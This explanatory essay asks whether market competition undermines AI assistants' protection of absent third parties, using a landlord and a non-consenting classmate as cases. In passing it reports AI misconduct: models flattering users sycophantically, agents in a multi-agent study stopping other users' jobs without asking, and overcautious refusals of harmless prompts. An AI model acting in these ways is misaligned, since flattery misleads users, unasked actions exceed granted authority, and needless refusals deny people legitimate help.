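# Competition as an argument against AI assistants protecting third parties

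## The argument, its premises and the terms it uses

AI assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini draft letters, make images, write software and, increasingly, run errands for their users. Much of this work affects people who never see the conversation, such as the person who receives a letter or appears in an image. A company that builds an assistant has to decide whether it should serve only its users, within the law, or also give weight to other people whom its help would harm.

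One objection to giving third parties any weight is based on competition. Users whose assistant resists a request can switch to another company's assistant or download a model that never resists. The harm happens anyway, and the careful company loses customers. If that is right, protecting third parties looks like a job for governments, and a company that takes it on alone will lose its market to companies that care less.

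### Two cases

A landlord wants a tenant to leave a flat. The landlord owes the tenant a relocation payment of $4,000, but the tenant has to claim it before moving out and does not seem to know this. The landlord asks an assistant for a series of letters about coming building works, inspections and a rent increase, worded so that the tenant will decide to leave without asking about money. The letters contain no lies or threats, and sending them is legal.

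In the other case, a student gives an assistant photographs of a classmate, who has not consented to any of this, and asks for a sexual image of them.

Both cases are invented, but each represents many similar requests. The landlord's request is lawful, the loss is money that someone could later repay, and an assistant could do most of the work while leaving out the harmful part. The student wants a sexual image of a real person who has not consented, which is a grave wrong in itself. Many legal systems forbid such images, and no milder version would satisfy the student.

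The landlord and the student are users. If the landlord uses a property-management app that runs on another company's model, the firm behind the app and the developer that trained the model also give the assistant instructions. The user, the deploying business and the developer are the assistant's *principals*, the parties it works for. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which sets out how the developer Anthropic wants its assistant Claude to behave, uses the word in this sense. It says that Claude should give weight to instructions from its principals and should also consider the interests of people who are not its principals.

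The tenant and the classmate are *third parties*, people who are affected by an assistant's work but are not its principals and take no part in the conversation. (Askell and colleagues also include people who are present without being principals, such as the other speaker when Claude translates for someone.) Because the tenant is absent, they cannot object or supply the fact about the payment. They also cannot take their custom elsewhere, because they were never a customer. Economists call this kind of loss an externality, a cost of a transaction that falls on someone outside it. Markets are bad at correcting externalities because the people who bear them have no say in the transaction and no custom to withdraw.

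*Protection* is anything an assistant does for a third party that means serving its user's wishes less fully. In the landlord case, the assistant could write the letters and mention that the tenant seems to be owed money, propose a different letter that offers the payment in return for an early moving date, or decline. In the student case, it can do little except decline. *AI should be a good citizen, not just a good assistant*, an essay from the research organisation Forethought, argues that refusals are not enough and that assistants should also act unasked in ways that help people other than the user. One of its examples is a city planner who points out a housing development's flood risk without being asked. The essay wants companies to keep to this norm even under competitive pressure, which is the point in dispute.

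A *permissive rival* is a competing assistant or model that gives the same help without the protection. Some are commercial products, and others are *open-weight models*, whose trained parameters (the numbers that determine what a model produces) anyone can download, run and alter. The difference matters to the student because a company that sells access to an image generator can add a safeguard later, but nobody can recall a model that people have already downloaded to thousands of private computers. A person with modest skill can also often train such a model to stop refusing requests. Open-weight models may be less capable than the best commercial ones, though how much that helps a third party depends on how hard the harmful task is.

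### The premises

When one developer builds protection in and no law or agreement binds its rivals to do the same, the protection is *unilateral*. The competitive argument is an argument against unilateral protection, and it has five premises:

1. Protection makes an assistant worse for some of its users.
2. Those users can switch to a permissive rival, and they will.
3. The harm then happens anyway.
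4. The protective developer shrinks and loses its influence.
5. Nobody has a duty to do something costly that achieves nothing, so the task of protecting third parties belongs to whoever can bind all developers at once.

Premise 1 is close to true by definition, since protecting a third party leaves the user worse off in some way. The open question is how many users lose something and how much. The landlord stands to lose $4,000. But an assistant cannot know its users' intentions, so it will sometimes mention the money owed to a tenant to a landlord who already intended to pay it, and that landlord is worse off too, if only through a moment's irritation. Askell and colleagues suggest that Claude imagine a thousand different people sending the same message and choose the best single way to respond to all of them. They observe that its choices work more like policies than individual decisions.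 A policy that protects tenants from the worst landlords therefore affects all the other landlords as well. In the same document, they list many ways to get this wrong, including citing unlikely harms, assuming bad intent and lecturing people who did not ask for ethical guidance, and they accept that such behavior makes Claude more annoying and less useful.

"Switch" in premise 2 can mean two things. The student might visit another image generator once, get the picture, and go on using the first assistant for homework. Or a user might cancel a subscription and move for good. A single visit is enough for the harm to happen elsewhere, but the developer shrinks only if people leave permanently and those people bring in a good part of its revenue. The argument seems tight largely because it uses one word for both, so evidence that users easily make one-off switches seems to count as evidence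 that they leave for good.

Premise 3, the *futility claim*, is that displacement is complete, so unilateral protection prevents no harm to third parties such as the tenant and the classmate. Premise 4, the *elimination claim*, is about the company, and is that a protective developer loses users until its conduct no longer matters.

Elimination matters especially to a developer that intends to do good by being large. Askell and colleagues describe Anthropic's existence as a bet that, if powerful AI is coming regardless, it is better to have developers focused on safety at the frontier. They call commercial success central to the company's mission because it pays for research on frontier models and gives the company more influence over policy and industry norms. A company that reasons this way has to care about losing users, since each one who leaves over a remark about a tenant's payment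 slightly reduces the influence the company says it exists to have.

Premise 5, the only moral premise, releases the developer from a duty and assigns that duty to somebody else. The release relies on a familiar justification, "if I don't do it, someone else will", or the *replacement excuse*. The assignment needs more support than it usually gets. If one party has no duty to do something, it doesn't follow that another party does, unless somebody must do it and the other party is able to.

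MacAskill and Davidson (2026) discuss a broader, related argument in *The importance of AI character*. They treat competitive pressure as the core counterargument to the whole project of choosing what character an AI system should have.

### How futility and elimination come apart

A little arithmetic keeps the two claims separate. Suppose users make *H* harmful requests of some kind in a year, across all assistants. A share *s* of them goes to the protective developer, whose assistant stops a proportion *p*. Of the requests it stops, a proportion *d* succeeds somewhere else. This last number is the *displacement rate*. The number of harms that protection prevents is then

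*H* × *s* × *p* × (1 − *d*).

As an illustration, if the protective developer receives a fifth of 100,000 requests a year and stops half of those, and the displacement rate *d* is 0.7, protection prevents 3,000 harms a year. Under the futility claim, *d* is 1, so protection prevents no harms however large the developer is. Under the elimination claim, the developer's share of requests, *s*, falls towards zero. If it falls from a fifth to a hundredth and nothing else changes, protection prevents 150 harms a year instead of 3,000.

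The formula counts only requests that an assistant stops, and counts them all alike. A landlord who reads the remark about the payment, reconsiders and pays has not been stopped and has no reason to go elsewhere, so the displacement rate leaves out harm prevented in this way. Remarks may change minds less often than refusals block requests, but the futility claim does not apply to remarks unless its defenders can also show that such landlords switch to an assistant that doesn't mention the payment.

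The futility claim can be true even if the elimination claim is false. Suppose every student whom an assistant turns away finds another image generator within the hour, so that displacement is complete. The refusal then does nothing to protect the classmate, but the developer loses almost no business, because few of its customers ever ask for such pictures and most of those who do keep using the assistant for homework.

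Elimination can also hold without futility, because protection can work while customers stay and still drive them away. For example, landlords who get a remark about the payment might mostly grumble, send a plainer letter and let the matter drop, so that many tenants receive their money. But property-management firms might move all their business to a rival at the end of the year because their staff complain about the remarks. That business would include the thousands of ordinary letters that never harmed anyone.

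This matters for premise 5, which concerns an act that is costly *and* achieves nothing. If displacement is complete but hardly anyone leaves, the act achieves nothing but is not costly. If users leave but displacement is partial, the act is costly but achieves something, at least until the users have gone, and the developer has to weigh harm it can prevent now against influence it might have later. Premise 5 doesn't resolve that choice, because it applies only if displacement is complete or the loss of users has run its full course.

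### Three conclusions and what each still needs

At most, the premises establish that the developer has no duty to prevent the harm. Some people conclude that it should therefore drop the protection, but a developer whose assistant writes the landlord's letters or makes the student's picture is taking part in the harm. Someone with no duty to guard a house may still have a duty not to burgle it, even if another burglar is waiting to do so. The conclusion therefore needs another premise, that taking part is no worse than standing by when the outcome is the same. This amounts to saying that the replacement excuse works. A developer that hopes to do good with its market position needs two further premises, that the influence it keeps by writing the letters will be put to good use and that this will outweigh whatever the protection would have achieved.

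Others would leave the protection of third parties to law. Their unstated premise is that legislators will act and that their rules can reach the permissive rivals. For the landlord, a law would have to stop assistants from writing letters that the landlord may lawfully write by hand, or else change what landlords may do. For the student, the law may already forbid the picture, but it is hard to enforce against a model running on a home computer. Relying on law also fits poorly with the strongest form of the futility claim. If displacement is complete because open-weight models are everywhere and beyond control, then binding every company in the country would not prevent the picture either. The case for leaving the task to law is best when displacement is mainly to companies that a regulator can find.

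A third group wants developers to coordinate on a *common floor*, a minimum of protection that all competing developers keep, by law or by agreement. The legal route overlaps with the previous group's position. An agreement without a law needs its own premises: the developers who matter would sign, each could tell whether the others were complying, competition law would allow it, and models outside the agreement would not attract most of the harmful requests. A floor for image generators could be quite effective if students mostly use the apps they already know, but nearly worthless if they go straight to a modified open-weight model.

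### What Anthropic and OpenAI publish about third parties

Anthropic and OpenAI, two of the largest developers, have published detailed descriptions of how their assistants should treat people outside the conversation. These documents describe intended behavior, which may differ from what the models do in practice. Anthropic warns that Claude's behavior may depart from the ideals in its constitution, and OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes the Model Spec as partly a target, usually set zero to three months ahead of current models.

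In Anthropic's January 2026 constitution, Askell and colleagues want Claude to act like a contractor who builds what clients ask for but follows the safety codes that protect other people. The comparison applies when the wishes of users or deploying businesses conflict with the wellbeing of third parties. It is somewhat too favorable, because a building code binds every contractor in town, so one who follows it does not lose the job to one who ignores it. The competitive argument starts from the fact that no such code binds Claude and its competitors for most lawful harms.

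The constitution has a few absolute prohibitions, which no instruction can lift. One covers sexual material involving children, so Claude must refuse to make the picture if the classmate is under 18. For most other harms, Claude weighs costs against benefits, considering how likely and how severe the harm is, whether it can be reversed, how many people it affects, whether anyone consented, and whether Claude causes it directly or helps a person who does. If the classmate is an adult, nearly all of these factors count against making the picture. The landlord's request is a closer call. Under the constitution, Claude should take care with help that is legal but moderately harmful to third parties, but should never assume that being unhelpful is automatically safe. One tenant would lose a sum that could be repaid, and the landlord, not Claude, would send the letters. Making a remark or offering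 an alternative draft fits that guidance better than refusing.

The list of factors also includes counterfactual impact, with freely available information as the example. Anthropic's rules thus include a limited form of the futility claim, that easy access to help elsewhere is one reason among several to worry less about giving it. But Anthropic also writes that it would be out of character for Claude to give, without hesitation, step-by-step instructions for making dangerous gases at home, even if the user could get the information elsewhere. Another passage makes displacement easier, because it says Claude should always be willing to tell users what it cannot help with so that they can look for help elsewhere. That passage is meant to protect users from businesses that restrict what the assistant may discuss, but a landlord could use it too.

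OpenAI's counterpart is the Model Spec, which the company rewrote on October 29, 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that the company did so because, as models take more consequential actions, they need good judgment in situations their instructions do not cover, while staying faithful to human intent. The new version rests on five values: being faithful to what people intend, minimizing harm, being honest and open, strengthening people's capacity to decide for themselves, and acting with care. Two of these values cover third parties. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), minimizing harm means respecting firm safety boundaries and accounting for the foreseeable consequences of a model's actions, and care includes attending to the circumstances of those affected.

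OpenAI also ranks instructions, in what it calls the chain of command. It explained in March that neither users nor businesses can override its hard rules, which cover such things as catastrophic risk, direct physical harm and breaking the law. Most of the other rules are defaults, which apply unless someone asks for something different. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the October text with its predecessor and found the chain of command and the company's red lines essentially unchanged. He noted, however, that the rule on controlling and reporting side effects had moved from the level nobody can override to the user level, where a user can set it aside by saying so. He regretted the move, but relayed an AI model's view that it makes little practical difference. He also found more emphasis at the top level on not exposing private personal information and not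 violating applicable laws.

Those hard rules would cover the student's request wherever the law forbids such pictures, but they probably would not cover the landlord's. OpenAI's March explanation gives the example of a user who wants a business plan for a tobacco company. The approved answer supplies the plan, while the disapproved one first asks the user to justify the venture ethically. OpenAI also said there that benefiting humanity is its own goal and not one its models should pursue autonomously, because a developer that trained models to obey or disobey according to the developer's view of the social good would be deciding morality for everyone. The October text lets the model mention consequences that a user has overlooked and might care about on reflection, as one might warn a friend against sending an angry email. That allowance would not cover a landlord who already knows what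 the letters are for.

So if both assistants behave as their developers intend, both will refuse the student. But ChatGPT may well write the landlord's letters without the unwelcome remark about $4,000 that Claude makes, and it would then be the permissive rival for that request.

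## Whether users leave an assistant that protects other people

If Claude mentions the tenant's $4,000 and ChatGPT writes the letters without comment, premises 1 and 2 imply that the landlord will end up using ChatGPT. The usual evidence for this is that people dislike an assistant that refuses or corrects them, which is true, but people also keep using many products that annoy them. Some may want a protection in everyone else's assistant but not in their own, and they would then support it in opinion polls while buying an assistant without it.

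### How much people dislike refusals and warnings

Chatbot Arena is a website where visitors type a prompt, read answers from two AI models and vote for the better one or declare a tie. Pasch (2025) analyzed 49,938 of these comparisons in *LLM Content Moderation and User Satisfaction*, using a classifier to identify ethical refusals, ethical disclaimers and technical refusals among the answers. In an ethical refusal, the model declines the task as illegal, immoral or unsafe. In an ethical disclaimer, it raises such a concern but does the task anyway. In a technical refusal, it cites a limitation, such as having no access to current prices.

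Normal answers won 36% of their comparisons, technical refusals won 16%, and ethical refusals won 8%, or 4% when compared with a normal answer. After adjusting for the models and for the length and relevance of the answers, Pasch found that ethical refusals lowered the chance of winning by about 37 percentage points and technical refusals by about 21. Voters may therefore resent the moral judgment as well as the missing answer, although the two kinds of refusal also tend to respond to different prompts.

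Answers with disclaimers are closer to what Claude might do for the landlord. They won 27% of the time against normal answers, and after the same adjustments the penalty was about 7 points, a fifth of the penalty for refusing. In one of Pasch's examples, the model writes that it does not encourage gambling and then supplies the betting formulas the user wanted, just as the landlord would get the letters along with the remark. But a warning about gambling gives nobody new information. A landlord who had forgotten the relocation payment might find a remark about it useful, while one who hoped the tenant had forgotten it might not welcome the reminder.

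Voters were a little more forgiving of refusals when a request was plainly harmful. Refusals won 11% of the time on prompts that OpenAI's moderation tool flagged and 7% on the rest. On prompts about illegal activity, they won 15% of the time, lost 34% and tied the rest. But 70% of the prompts that drew an ethical refusal were not flagged, including jokes and questions about cheating in video games. Much of the measured dislike is therefore a reaction to an overcautious assistant, and a developer could remove that part without giving up any protection worth having.

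Users' reactions also depend on how an assistant holds back. In *Let Them Down Easy!* (2025), Zheng, Hu and colleagues had 480 participants rate 3,840 pairs of requests and responses. Flat refusals drew the worst reactions. Partial compliance, which gives general information but leaves out the details someone would need to act on it, cut negative reactions by more than half. The user's reason for asking made almost no difference. A letter offering the tenant the payment in return for an early moving date is a kind of partial compliance. The student's request can't be partly met, so the student will get a flat refusal.

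People annoyed by a refusal may still be satisfied with the assistant's other answers. *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"* (2026) describes an experiment in which participants received no refusals, a few or many. They rated refusals even lower than hallucinations, which are false answers that a model presents as fact, and an explanation raised the average rating of an occasional refusal only from 1.23 to 1.91. Yet receiving refusals did not significantly change how satisfied people were with the assistant's genuine answers. The assistant in that experiment refused because it was unable to help, and a refusal on moral grounds might affect people's view of it more. If it does not, the student who is refused the picture will think no worse of the assistant's help with homework.

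### From annoyance to leaving

A vote in Chatbot Arena is free and doesn't commit the voter to using the model. It concerns one answer, while a subscription covers thousands. The voter also sees both answers side by side, whereas a landlord who uses Claude doesn't see the letter that ChatGPT would have written. Voters can choose the other model without giving up a chat history, learning a new app or moving a company's documents.

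A rough sum shows how far apart dislike and departure can be. Suppose that a user meets *n* protective interventions a year, each costing them an amount *a* in time, money or irritation. The assistant is worth *g* more to them each year than its best rival in every other respect, and moving would cost them *c*. In the first year they gain by moving for good only if

*n* × *a* > *g* + *c*.

Users will take a single request elsewhere if *a* exceeds the minute or two it takes to open another app, and it easily does for the student.

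Suppose a property-management firm uses an assistant to draft 2,000 letters a year, and the assistant adds a remark about the tenant's rights to 100 of them. If each remark wastes half a minute, the firm loses 50 minutes a year. If the assistant's drafts each need five seconds less correction than a rival's, the firm saves nearly three hours, so it has no reason to leave. If the assistant instead refuses to write those 100 letters, and staff spend twenty minutes writing each by hand, the firm loses 33 hours and will at least open a second account with a rival. These numbers are invented, but judging from this example, whether users leave may depend more on how an assistant protects third parties than on whether it does.

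Usage logs are better evidence than votes because they record what people did next. Chatbots choose their words partly at random, so the same model sometimes answers and sometimes refuses nearly identical prompts. Kireyev (2026), in *RAW*, used this variation to study how users respond to refusals, matching conversations from public logs by the content and riskiness of the first prompt and checking whether the user sent another message after the model's first reply. The logs covered 15 models, some of them in two different pools of conversations. In seven of the 13 combinations of model and pool with enough data for a precise estimate, a refusal lowered the chance of another message by 3 to 17 percentage points. The other six showed no distinguishable effect.

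Much of the apparent loss disappeared when Kireyev compared similar prompts. For one model, Koala-13b, users who met a refusal were 21 points less likely to continue than users who did not, but matching shrank the gap to 3 points. People who send risky prompts tend to leave early whatever the model replies. A company that only counted the users who left after a refusal would badly overestimate how many its refusals drove away.

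Some users stayed after a refusal and tried to get the same assistant to give in. In one large set of conversations with GPT-3.5-turbo, 78% of the non-empty messages that followed a refusal repeated the refused request or pushed it further. For users who did stop writing, the logs don't show whether they went to a rival, gave up, or came back later with a different question. Kireyev therefore describes the result as a loss within a conversation, not a measure of lost accounts, and warns that enthusiasts and testers are overrepresented on these sites.

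A few small failures may be enough to make users leave. Kireyev cites a study of a banking chatbot by Li and colleagues (2020), in which a single failure to make progress preceded about 45% of long-term abandonments, and three or fewer preceded 90%. But a customer whose request stalls has little other use for a banking chatbot and can telephone the bank instead, whereas a user whose general assistant declines one request may still find it useful for many other tasks, such as writing emails.

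Kireyev and Vitorino (2025), in *User preferences for large language model refusals*, used votes from LMArena (formerly Chatbot Arena) to estimate how people choose between models when some prompts are risky and some models may refuse them. Proprietary models refused more often than open-source ones but gave better answers, and they kept larger estimated market shares. Weaker open-source models competed effectively for the risky prompts. This is what we would expect if people took particular requests elsewhere and kept a better assistant for everything else. However, the shares come from a statistical model fitted to votes, so they cannot establish that paying customers behave this way.

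All this supports the part of premise 2 about single requests much more than the part about permanent departures. Downloads of Claude rose after Anthropic's 2026 dispute with the Pentagon, which suggests that some people may even choose an assistant because of its developer's principles.

### Taking the side of someone who is absent

Refusals are an imperfect measure of protection, because many of them protect nobody in particular. A closer test uses an assistant that hears one side of a quarrel and either backs its user or speaks up for the absent person. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments of this kind with 2,405 participants. (*Sycophancy* is excessive agreement or flattery.) In the most realistic one, 800 people each recalled a real conflict of their own and discussed it with an AI model for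 eight rounds. The researchers randomly assigned each person a model that endorsed what they had done or one that disapproved of it.

The disapproving model did the absent person some good. Participants who talked to the endorsing model were about 10% less willing to apologize, put things right or change their own behavior, and 25% more convinced that they had been in the right. In letters to the other person, 75% of participants who had talked to the disapproving model apologized or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had talked to the endorsing model. Endorsing responses also mentioned the other person, or considered that person's point of view, significantly less often.

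Participants nonetheless rated the endorsing model's answers as better, trusted it more and, in the live conversations, put their likelihood of using it again for similar questions 13% higher. The difference was about 0.6 of a point on a seven-point scale, which implies an average of roughly 4.7 for the model that told people they were wrong. That is above the midpoint, so after eight rounds with that model people were still, on average, inclined to use it again.

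The comparison probably overstates how much users would mind milder protection. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) explain in an earlier preprint that they instructed one model to treat the user's actions as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable" and the other to treat them as the opposite. Neither model is much like an assistant that drafts the landlord's letter and adds a sentence about the payment. The experiments had no neutral condition, because participants tended to read neutral answers as approval.

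Participants also did not choose between the two models. Each used only one, without paying for it, and then rated how likely they were to use it again. A direct test of premise 2 would let people use both kinds of assistant for a few weeks, on ordinary tasks as well as contested ones, and record which they kept. Ideally, the researchers would also tell them what each assistant was doing. Participants often called the endorsing model "objective" or "fair", and Cheng and colleagues suggest in the preprint that preferences might shift once the flattery becomes visible. That may be optimistic, since the senior author, Dan Jurafsky, says in an article by Stanford University (2026) that users are aware that models flatter them.

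Competition could also weaken an assistant's protection of other people before any customer leaves. When Cheng and colleagues tested 11 leading models, the models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than people did. They also affirmed the user in 51% of a set of quarrels in which members of an online forum had found the user at fault. Developers train models partly on users' immediate ratings, and Cheng and colleagues think this has probably already pushed the models toward appeasement. If so, users' slight preference for agreement can change an assistant through their ratings, even if it is too weak to make anyone cancel a subscription. A developer can stop this by changing what it rewards in training, but its ratings will be somewhat lower.

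### What people want in other people's machines

Self-driving cars pose a starker version of this conflict. In *The social dilemma of autonomous vehicles*, Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan (2015) ran six online surveys of Americans about cars that must kill either their passengers or pedestrians. In the first survey, 76% of the 182 participants thought it more moral for a car to sacrifice one passenger than to kill ten pedestrians. Their median answer on how to program such cars was 85, on a scale from 0 (protect the passenger at all costs) to 100 (minimize deaths).

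They were much less keen to own a car that would sacrifice its passengers to save more people. In another survey, 259 participants imagined riding with a coworker or a family member. Their median likelihood of buying a car that would sacrifice both passengers was 19 out of 100, compared with 50 for a car that would protect them even if it killed ten or twenty pedestrians. In a further survey, 267 participants divided 100 points among several possible algorithms. The algorithm that would kill its own passenger to save ten people got a median of 50 points for morality, 50 for use in other people's cars, and 33 for a car they would buy themselves.

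If people feel this way about assistants, a tenant will want landlords' assistants to mention the payment and a landlord will want a silent one, and the same person might hold both views on different days. Developers would find that the public approves of protection but customers choose assistants without it. Forethought's case for assistants that act as good citizens relies on that public approval. To decide which protections are uncontroversial, Forethought proposes imagining asking all users how models should behave in every situation, including when someone else is using the model. Users might then want models to steer everyone gently toward actions that leave people better off overall. The car surveys suggest that many would say so, but market demand depends on what each person chooses for themselves.

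The surveys are limited evidence about assistants for several reasons. The passenger stood to lose their life, and few users of an assistant risk anything comparable. Nobody could buy the cars, so respondents were guessing about an imaginary product, and Bonnefon and colleagues warned that early opinion on a new public issue might not last. Almost everyone who rides in a car is also a pedestrian, so they have a personal reason to want considerate cars on the road. Landlords and tenants trade places less often, and a landlord who does not expect to be a tenant again has little to gain from other landlords using considerate assistants.

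Approval also depended heavily on how much good the sacrifice would do. When a car could save only one pedestrian by killing its passenger, just 23% approved. The relocation payment is also a one-for-one trade, since every dollar the tenant receives comes from the landlord. People might still approve of a remark about it because the landlord already owes the money. The classmate would suffer a serious wrong, while the student would lose only a picture, so refusing the student should be popular in both roles, except with the few people who want such pictures.

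Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026) provide some evidence in *Worse Together* on what happens when everyone has a loyal assistant. They gave simulated users competing claims on a shared resource, such as a computing budget or a clinic's calendar, and compared one AI agent acting for everybody with a team in which each user had their own agent. The teams did worse in all four settings. When simulated researchers shared a budget, a team of Claude Opus 5 agents that could message one another achieved 30% of the best possible result, against 64% for a single agent. With Claude Sonnet 5, the team achieved 12% and the single agent 32%.

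The group's poor results seem to come mostly from bad coordination rather than from agents' loyalty to their own users. In the larger teams, many agents never acted. Some GPT and Qwen agents stopped or shrank other users' jobs without asking, and episodes where they did so usually scored higher. At the clinic, agents had to fit urgent patients into a full calendar by moving someone else's routine appointment and then rebooking that person. Opus 5 agents often gave the urgent patient a later day to avoid disturbing a routine booking, which was misplaced consideration for a third party. When Paliskara and colleagues told every agent to insist on a same-day visit, to act on information from other callers and to finish the booking before ending the call, the Opus 5 team's success rate rose from 70.5% to 95.3%, above the single agent's 84.3%.

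The experiment did not test which arrangement people would choose. It gives users a practical reason to want some consideration built into other people's agents, since a user whose agent must share a calendar or a budget can lose out when the agents fail to cooperate. It also suggests that developers could often secure that cooperation through clear procedures, without making any agent care less about its own user.

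Forethought does not explain how a company that kept to the norm under competitive pressure would make up for lost customers, but the behavior it recommends should not drive many away. Forethought wants an assistant's socially minded tendencies to be uncontroversial and open to public view, to rank below rules such as not deceiving people, and to trade off only "slightly" against helpfulness to the user. A remark about the tenant's payment fits that description fairly well, but refusing to write the landlord's letters does not.

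### Whether competition would wash out a developer's choices

MacAskill and Davidson discuss the "core counterargument" that a developer's choices about AI character might have only a marginal effect on the world because of two forces. They use "character" to mean the stable dispositions that shape how a system handles ethically significant situations.

Competition for profit, user satisfaction, public approval, and economic and military power might push every leading company toward the same narrow range of characters, perhaps a maximally helpful assistant that seldom refuses and often flatters. It might instead push companies to let each user set the assistant's character, in which case a landlord would switch off a remark meant to protect a tenant.

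The second force is the user. Someone determined to do something will usually ignore an assistant's objections or tell it to behave differently. Many will also get around it by tricking the model, splitting up the task, changing the model's instructions or retraining it. The landlord can do this without technical skill. They can ask for a notice of building works on Monday and a notice of a rent increase on Thursday, and never mention the tenant's payment, so the assistant sees nothing to remark on. The developer loses no customers this way, so evasion weakens protection without supporting the claim that protective developers shrink.

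MacAskill and Davidson grant that these forces considerably narrow what a developer can achieve, but deny that the forces determine everything. One reason they give is that the constraints are loose. Companies with very different cultures succeed in the same industry, and Claude, Gemini, ChatGPT and Grok already differ in meaningful ways. Only a handful of companies may lead in powerful AI, or just one at the crucial time. Progress may also be too fast for markets to eliminate choices that make a small or moderate difference to profit.

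For the landlord, this is plausible while assistants differ noticeably in quality. A good assistant then has a large *g* in the sum above, which outweighs many small annoyances. If rivals become nearly interchangeable, *g* shrinks and the remark starts to matter. The appeal to speed is also less reassuring than it looks, because users can change assistants in an afternoon even if companies take years to fail.

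The same reply is stronger in the student's case if the classmate is under 18. MacAskill and Davidson give sexual material involving children as an example of something the public cares about intensely, so a company that competes for public approval has a commercial reason to refuse. That reason is weak for the developer of an obscure image generator with no reputation to lose. Loose constraints therefore allow a well-known developer to refuse and survive, but they do not stop the student from getting the picture elsewhere.

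MacAskill and Davidson add that users often have only a vague idea of what they want. Their example is someone who asks an AI system how to vote and would be content with many kinds of answer. Similarly, many landlords who ask for a letter about moving out have not thought about whether it should mention the relocation payment, and would accept a draft that did. The landlord in the running case has thought about it and wants the tenant to leave without asking about money. An assistant's defaults can therefore help tenants a lot when the landlord has not considered the payment, but rather little when the landlord is determined to leave it out.

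Another reply is that the market may be path-dependent, meaning that early events can settle which of several stable outcomes it reaches. People do not yet have firm expectations of AI. They might get used to assistants with ethical commitments and be shocked by one that helps with something shabby, or they might come to see assistants purely as tools and expect help with anything legal. Companies would build assistants to fit whichever expectation took hold. MacAskill and Davidson also mention slower sources of path-dependence, such as the data companies collect for training, employees' reluctance to change course, and each generation of AI's role in developing the next.

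If this is right, the landlord's reaction to the remark depends partly on the assistants they used before. An experiment by Zheng and colleagues offers a little support. The model's behavior explained about 22% of the variation in how ethically appropriate people found its response, while the user's intent explained almost none. Zheng and colleagues conclude that models' behavior shapes people's beliefs about how models should behave. A simpler reading is that people call a response inappropriate when it annoys them, and ratings of single responses cannot show that a habit has formed.

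Path-dependence can work for or against protection. If flattering assistants reach most people first, they may set the expectation that later developers have to meet. Forethought raises a similar worry about a plan to start with assistants that have no socially minded tendencies and add them later, since users may by then expect assistants without them. For the student's request, the main open question is what the public tolerates from companies, more than what users expect. MacAskill and Davidson imagine one future in which people criticize developers for letting customers train away a model's ethical limits, and another in which hardly anyone objects. In the first, fewer companies might offer tools that would make the picture, at least among those that care about criticism.

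They also suggest smoothing the transition to more powerful AI. Governments will eventually make demands about how AI systems behave. The United States, for instance, would not accept a system that might try to overthrow its government. Developers could work out in advance what a broad coalition of powerful parties would accept, get their agreement and, ideally, make compliance verifiable. This would help most where powerful parties fear one another's AI. Such a coalition seldom represents tenants owed $4,000 or classmates in photographs, so it would need a reason beyond its members' own security to protect them.

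The most useful reply in the landlord's case is that some changes barely bother users and do a lot of good. MacAskill and Davidson observe that a user may find it mildly annoying when an assistant encourages them to reflect on their values, but not annoying enough to switch. Pasch's figures for disclaimers and Zheng and colleagues' for partial compliance are broadly consistent with that. Suppose that one landlord in twenty pays after reading the assistant's remark. The remarks are then worth an average of $200 each to tenants, and they irritate the other nineteen landlords for a few seconds. But the irritation is small largely because a landlord can ignore the remark, and the landlord who most needs to hear it is the most likely to ignore it. A stronger protection would help more of the tenants whose landlords ignore the remark, but it would also give more landlords a reason to leave.

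Refusing the student also loses a developer little business, in this case because few users of a general assistant ask for such pictures. MacAskill and Davidson make a related point about constitutional crises, which they say happen so seldom that market pressure will not directly shape how an AI system behaves in one, even though its behavior could have huge consequences. But requests that are rare for one business can be common for another. Letters meant to get tenants out are a tiny part of the business for the developer of a general assistant, while a company that sells a property-management app may see them every week, and the landlords who send them are its customers. That company chooses a model for thousands of users at once, can test several on the same letters and will notice if one keeps bringing up relocation payments. It can instruct the model not to comment, if the developer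 permits that, or buy a different model. Similarly, requests like the student's may be most of the business of a site that specializes in sexual images. A developer that sells to such companies could lose a large account over a protection that hardly any individual subscriber would leave for.

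## When competition lowers a firm's ethical standards

A developer that might lose a large account over a protection can keep either the protection or the account. Premise 4 is about developers that keep their protections and shrink until their conduct no longer matters. Economists who study competition and ethics have paid more attention to firms that stay in business by lowering their standards. The tenant is no better off either way, since fewer landlords will see a remark about the $4,000. But the difference matters to a developer that hopes to do good by being large, because a company that has given up one protection can still use its size for other things.

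### Virtue as an expense

The economist William Baumol argued that "perfect market forms impose vice rather than virtue". Baumol and Batey Blackman (1992), in *Perfect Markets and Easy Virtue*, looked at perfect competition, in which many firms sell the same thing and newcomers can enter whenever there is money to be made. As Ponthière and Stevens (2024) explain Baumol's reasoning in *The Morality of Markets. A Critique*, if a firm spends money on doing good beyond what it needs to make its product, a rival that saves the money can charge less and take the firm's customers. A firm can therefore afford costly virtue only if it has some market power or if the virtue pays for itself, for example by attracting customers or staff.

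The market for leading AI assistants is far from perfect competition, because a handful of developers sell products that differ noticeably. Companies that host open-weight models come closer. Any of them can offer the same model, and one that paid for extra safeguards would be selling much the same product at a higher cost. Baumol's argument also concerns spending, whereas a developer spends almost nothing to generate a remark about a tenant's payment but loses the landlord's goodwill.

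Shleifer (2004), in *Does Competition Destroy Ethical Behavior?*, reaches a similar conclusion without assuming perfect competition. He treats ethical conduct as a good that business owners buy less of when they are poorer. Suppose a shoe manufacturer dislikes employing children. A competitor hires them at low wages and cuts its prices, so the manufacturer has to cut prices too and earns less. It may go out of business. Even if it survives, its owner has less money to spend on avoiding child labor and may start hiring children as well, without having become any greedier.

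Shleifer tells similar stories about high executive pay, the manipulation of reported earnings and bribes that reduce a firm's taxes. His fifth example, the commercialization of universities, most resembles the case of AI assistants, because the questionable conduct brings in revenue instead of cutting costs. Universities use money from commercial sport and research to compete for professors and students, and a university that forgoes this money may fall too far behind to catch up. Shleifer uses these examples to illustrate a mechanism and does not try to measure how much of the conduct competition causes.

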